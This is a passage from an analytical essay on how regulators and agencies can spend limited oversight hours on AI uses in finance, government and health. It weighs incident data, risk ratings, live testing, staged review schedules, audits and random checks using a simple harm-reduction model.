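US federal agencies publish risk labels for their own AI, which few companies do. Most agencies must release an inventory of their AI uses every year, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to. A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to label a use *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these uses before launch,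 assess their impact and continue to monitor them. In December 2024, under an earlier version of the label, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227, about 13%, as affecting rights or safety.

This label depends on how a use of AI can affect people, so a simple scoring formula can qualify, while a sophisticated tool for drafting memos usually will not. It is therefore closer to h than a bank's materiality rating is. But agencies apply the label to their own systems, and the words "principal basis" allow them to argue, as employers in New York City can, that a person makes the real decision. Even if an official approves 99% of a system's recommendations, the agency could say that the official's judgment is the principal basis.

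The inventories do not show how many hours of review each use received. An agency may have spent months reviewing one high-impact system and an afternoon reviewing another, and both would have the same label.

### What incident data can show about harm

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public record of harm from AI, relies heavily on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that journalists took more interest in it.

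Reporting bias is a serious problem for anyone using this data to direct oversight. Suppose that in one year companies' chatbots insult customers 100 times and loan models wrongly refuse 10,000 people. If half of the insults reach the news but only one in a thousand of the refusals does, the database will contain 50 insults and 10 refusals. Insults will look five times as common as wrongful refusals, even though refusals were 100 times as common and each did far more damage.

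Many incidents also involve criminals, such as scammers who use fake videos, so no bank examiner could have prevented them by reviewing a bank's AI. Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many systems are in use, since fifty failures among a million chatbots would be less alarming than fifty among a hundred.

Supervisors have their own data, but some of it has a similar bias. Jessica Rusu told the Treasury Committee that the FCA monitors complaints and social media, and Geale mentioned the financial ombudsman's cases. People complain only about harm they notice, so these sources will also miss most wrongful loan refusals.

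No study appears to have compared the hours overseers spend on different AI uses with the harm those uses do, so the claim that their attention ends up in the wrong places is untested. The evidence shows what overseers ask for and, very roughly, which harms become public. Neither is enough to calculate how much harm overseers could prevent by moving an hour from one use to another.

### Uses that resist review

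Indirect evidence suggests that k is low for many generative AI uses. According to PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, found that some firms could not clearly explain which models they used, how outputs were generated or whether prompts and responses had been kept. In several cases, firms relied on their suppliers' assurances. If a client complains that a chatbot misled them and the firm has not saved the conversation, an examiner could spend a week on the case and learn almost nothing. Requiring firms to keep the conversations would help more than sending a second examiner.

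Legal powers can also limit k. Credit unions increasingly rely on outside companies for AI-driven services, but their federal regulator has no authority to examine those companies, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Examiners therefore have to ask the credit union about a supplier's model instead of the company that built it. GAO recommended that Congress consider granting the regulator this authority, but Congress had not done so as of February 2025.

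Examiners also need to be able to act on what they find. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee warned that recent limits on criticizing banks obstruct oversight, according to Law360. If they do, k has fallen for every use, because a fault that an examiner notices but cannot get the bank to correct does as much harm as before.

Opaque uses are not always hard to review, as Blattner, Nelson and Spiess showed with their targeted audit of a complex credit model. Hidden uses may also be easy to review once somebody finds them. If an employee pastes complaints into an unapproved chatbot, a supervisor can compare the summaries with the originals in an afternoon. Some uses are probably easy to review and others hard, as the model allows, so it can't be right to have a general rule that overseers should look at hidden uses, or at familiar ones.

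### Many small risks

*Risk-based regulation* means scoring firms or activities by risk and concentrating on those with the highest scores. The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin warn in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010) that regulators who use it tend to focus on known and familiar risks and can neglect lower risks that are numerous and widespread enough to be dangerous together. They add in *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012) that low-risk activities usually make up most of what a regulator oversees.

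This describes AI in finance well. In the UK survey published in 2026, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as high in materiality. Suppose a supervisor oversees one high-rated use with an expected harm of 80 and 1,000 low-rated uses with an expected harm of 0.5 each. Together the low-rated uses have an expected harm of 500, more than six times that of the high-rated one.

Most of the harm comes from the low-rated uses, but reviewing them one at a time would waste the supervisor's hours. With k at 0.1, the first hour of review prevents about 7.6 units of harm on the high-rated use and about 0.05 on a low-rated use.

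The supervisor needs a method that works on many small uses at once. If 200 of them run on the same supplier's product, together they do 100 units of harm, and the first hour spent fixing that product could prevent about 9.5 units. That hour is then better spent on the product than on the high-rated system. This also makes the gap in the credit union regulator's powers more serious, because a single supplier can be the source of many small risks.

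Ratings can also be wrong. A low-rated check might freeze innocent customers' accounts, and a supervisor that uses ratings to decide what to review will not learn of the error until enough of those customers complain.

### The case for starting with familiar uses

Overseers can reasonably argue that they start with uses they understand in order to learn. A supervisor who has seen AI fail in small, clear cases may be better prepared for large, obscure ones, and a bank that has had sensible conversations with supervisors about its complaint summarizer may be more open about its payment agent. Mutton told the Treasury Committee that AI could appropriately move into more material work if there was suitable regulation and firms understood the AI they used. He wanted supervisors to watch for firms that made this move without improving their understanding and safeguards to match.

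In the model, hours spent on the loan model this year raise k for the agent next year through learning. If the agent is hard to review, spending all 20 hours on the loan model adds only 3 units of harm. If the experience then raised k for the agent from 0.01 to 0.05, the best split would leave 30.8 units less harm in every later year. But if the agent is already easy to review, spending all the hours on the loan model adds 53.3 units of harm a year.

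The defense also depends on skills transferring to newer systems, and knowing how to read regression coefficients is little help with an agent that plans its own steps. Mutton said that people with backgrounds in credit risk, market risk or trading used to dominate supervision at the Bank, and that it had come to need more skills in operational risk and technology. This suggests that experience with the old models was not enough. An overseer that relies on this defense should also be able to say when it will move on from simple models, because five years of reviewing scorecards is hard to describe as preparation for overseeing newer systems.

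In a speech on July 7, 2026, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She was also working with regulators in other countries to emphasize innovation in banking. In a speech that May, she had said that banks were relying on their existing risk-management frameworks to guide their use of AI (The Daily Record, 2026).

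The model supports lighter treatment if the hours saved go to reviewing more harmful uses of AI. Suppose the supervisor cuts its review of the loan model from 20 hours to 3. Total harm falls from 82.7 to 29.4 if it spends the other 17 hours on an agent that is easy to review, but rises to 94.8 if it leaves them unused. Lighter treatment could still be worthwhile in the second case if it let banks introduce AI that helped customers, such as people whom older models had wrongly refused, but it would not improve where attention goes.

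Bowman's approach also depends on someone correctly identifying the low-risk uses. Banks have an incentive to rate their own uses as low-risk, so her proposal would be safer if supervisors tested a few of these ratings.

### What different remedies would change

Monitoring outcomes is the most promising way to raise k for obscure uses, because the overseer does not need to understand the system. The FCA already expects firms to test outcomes, and Geale admitted that his supervisors would probably not spot a rogue piece of data but would rely on seeing strange results. But only around half of the UK firms that answered the latest full survey reported ongoing monitoring, so supervisors may not always have results to check.

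Firms can also measure harm that nobody complains about, though it takes more effort. For example, a bank could approve a random 200 of the applicants who narrowly missed its loan model's cutoff. If 190 of them repaid, the bank would learn that it was turning away mostly good borrowers, at the cost of ten defaults. It should not try this with applicants who are very likely to default, because a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower too.

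The FCA's AI live testing gives selected firms more scrutiny as they introduce a product than they would get in day-to-day supervision. Rusu gave the example of a firm that wanted to turn a typed chatbot into one that could hold a conversation, and had to set limits so that it would decline to give personal advice. The FCA plans to publish what the firms tested and how it turned out.

Live testing is voluntary and small. Fifty-odd firms had applied by October 2025. Rusu said she had kept acceptance rates at about 30% over the past four years, which would mean around 15 firms. She also said the FCA was careful to accept only firms it thought would benefit the market. A firm with something to hide is unlikely to apply, so live testing will not find hidden uses. Its main benefit in the model is that supervisors learn how such systems fail, and other firms can read the results.

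Utah is trying a review schedule that is most intense at the start. According to *Becker's Hospital Review* (October 2026), the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

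If the AI prescribed wrongly for 1% of patients, a physician who recognized every mistake would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. If it prescribed wrongly for one patient in 1,000, the chance among the first 500 would be only 39%. Rare mistakes could therefore go unnoticed until physicians were checking only the weekly sample. That risk is acceptable for acne because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but the same schedule would be too short for drugs that can kill.

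The Utah approach suits a use that everyone knows about and that changes little. After a major update, the AI could make different mistakes, so the evidence from the first 500 patients would count for less. Banks whose suppliers change their models several times a year would have to return to the first stage often, or accept weaker evidence.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to the AI that developers use internally could raise k a great deal, as METR's work with Anthropic suggests. But an auditor who only confirmed that a company had followed its own written procedures could approve a dangerous system, as Bromley and Powell's account of means-ends decoupling would predict. The audits also will not cover the banks, hospitals and employers that adapt these models for their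 own purposes.

Random checks address whether overseers are looking in the right places, which the other remedies mostly do not. Suppose a bank has rated hundreds of AI uses as low-risk and 5% of them are harmful. A supervisor who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is about 6%, so random checks are much better at revealing that a bank routinely underrates risk than at finding a single disastrous use. Supervisors could improve the odds by drawing more of the sample from uses that affect many customers.

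A sample from the inventory will miss AI that the bank never listed. To find it, supervisors need another source, such as the software inventories and platform changes that state examiners may request, payments to AI suppliers, or records of which outside tools employees visit. They should also note how long each check took and what harm it found. After a few hundred checks, they could roughly estimate h and k for uses they normally ignore and compare them with those for the loan models they review every year.
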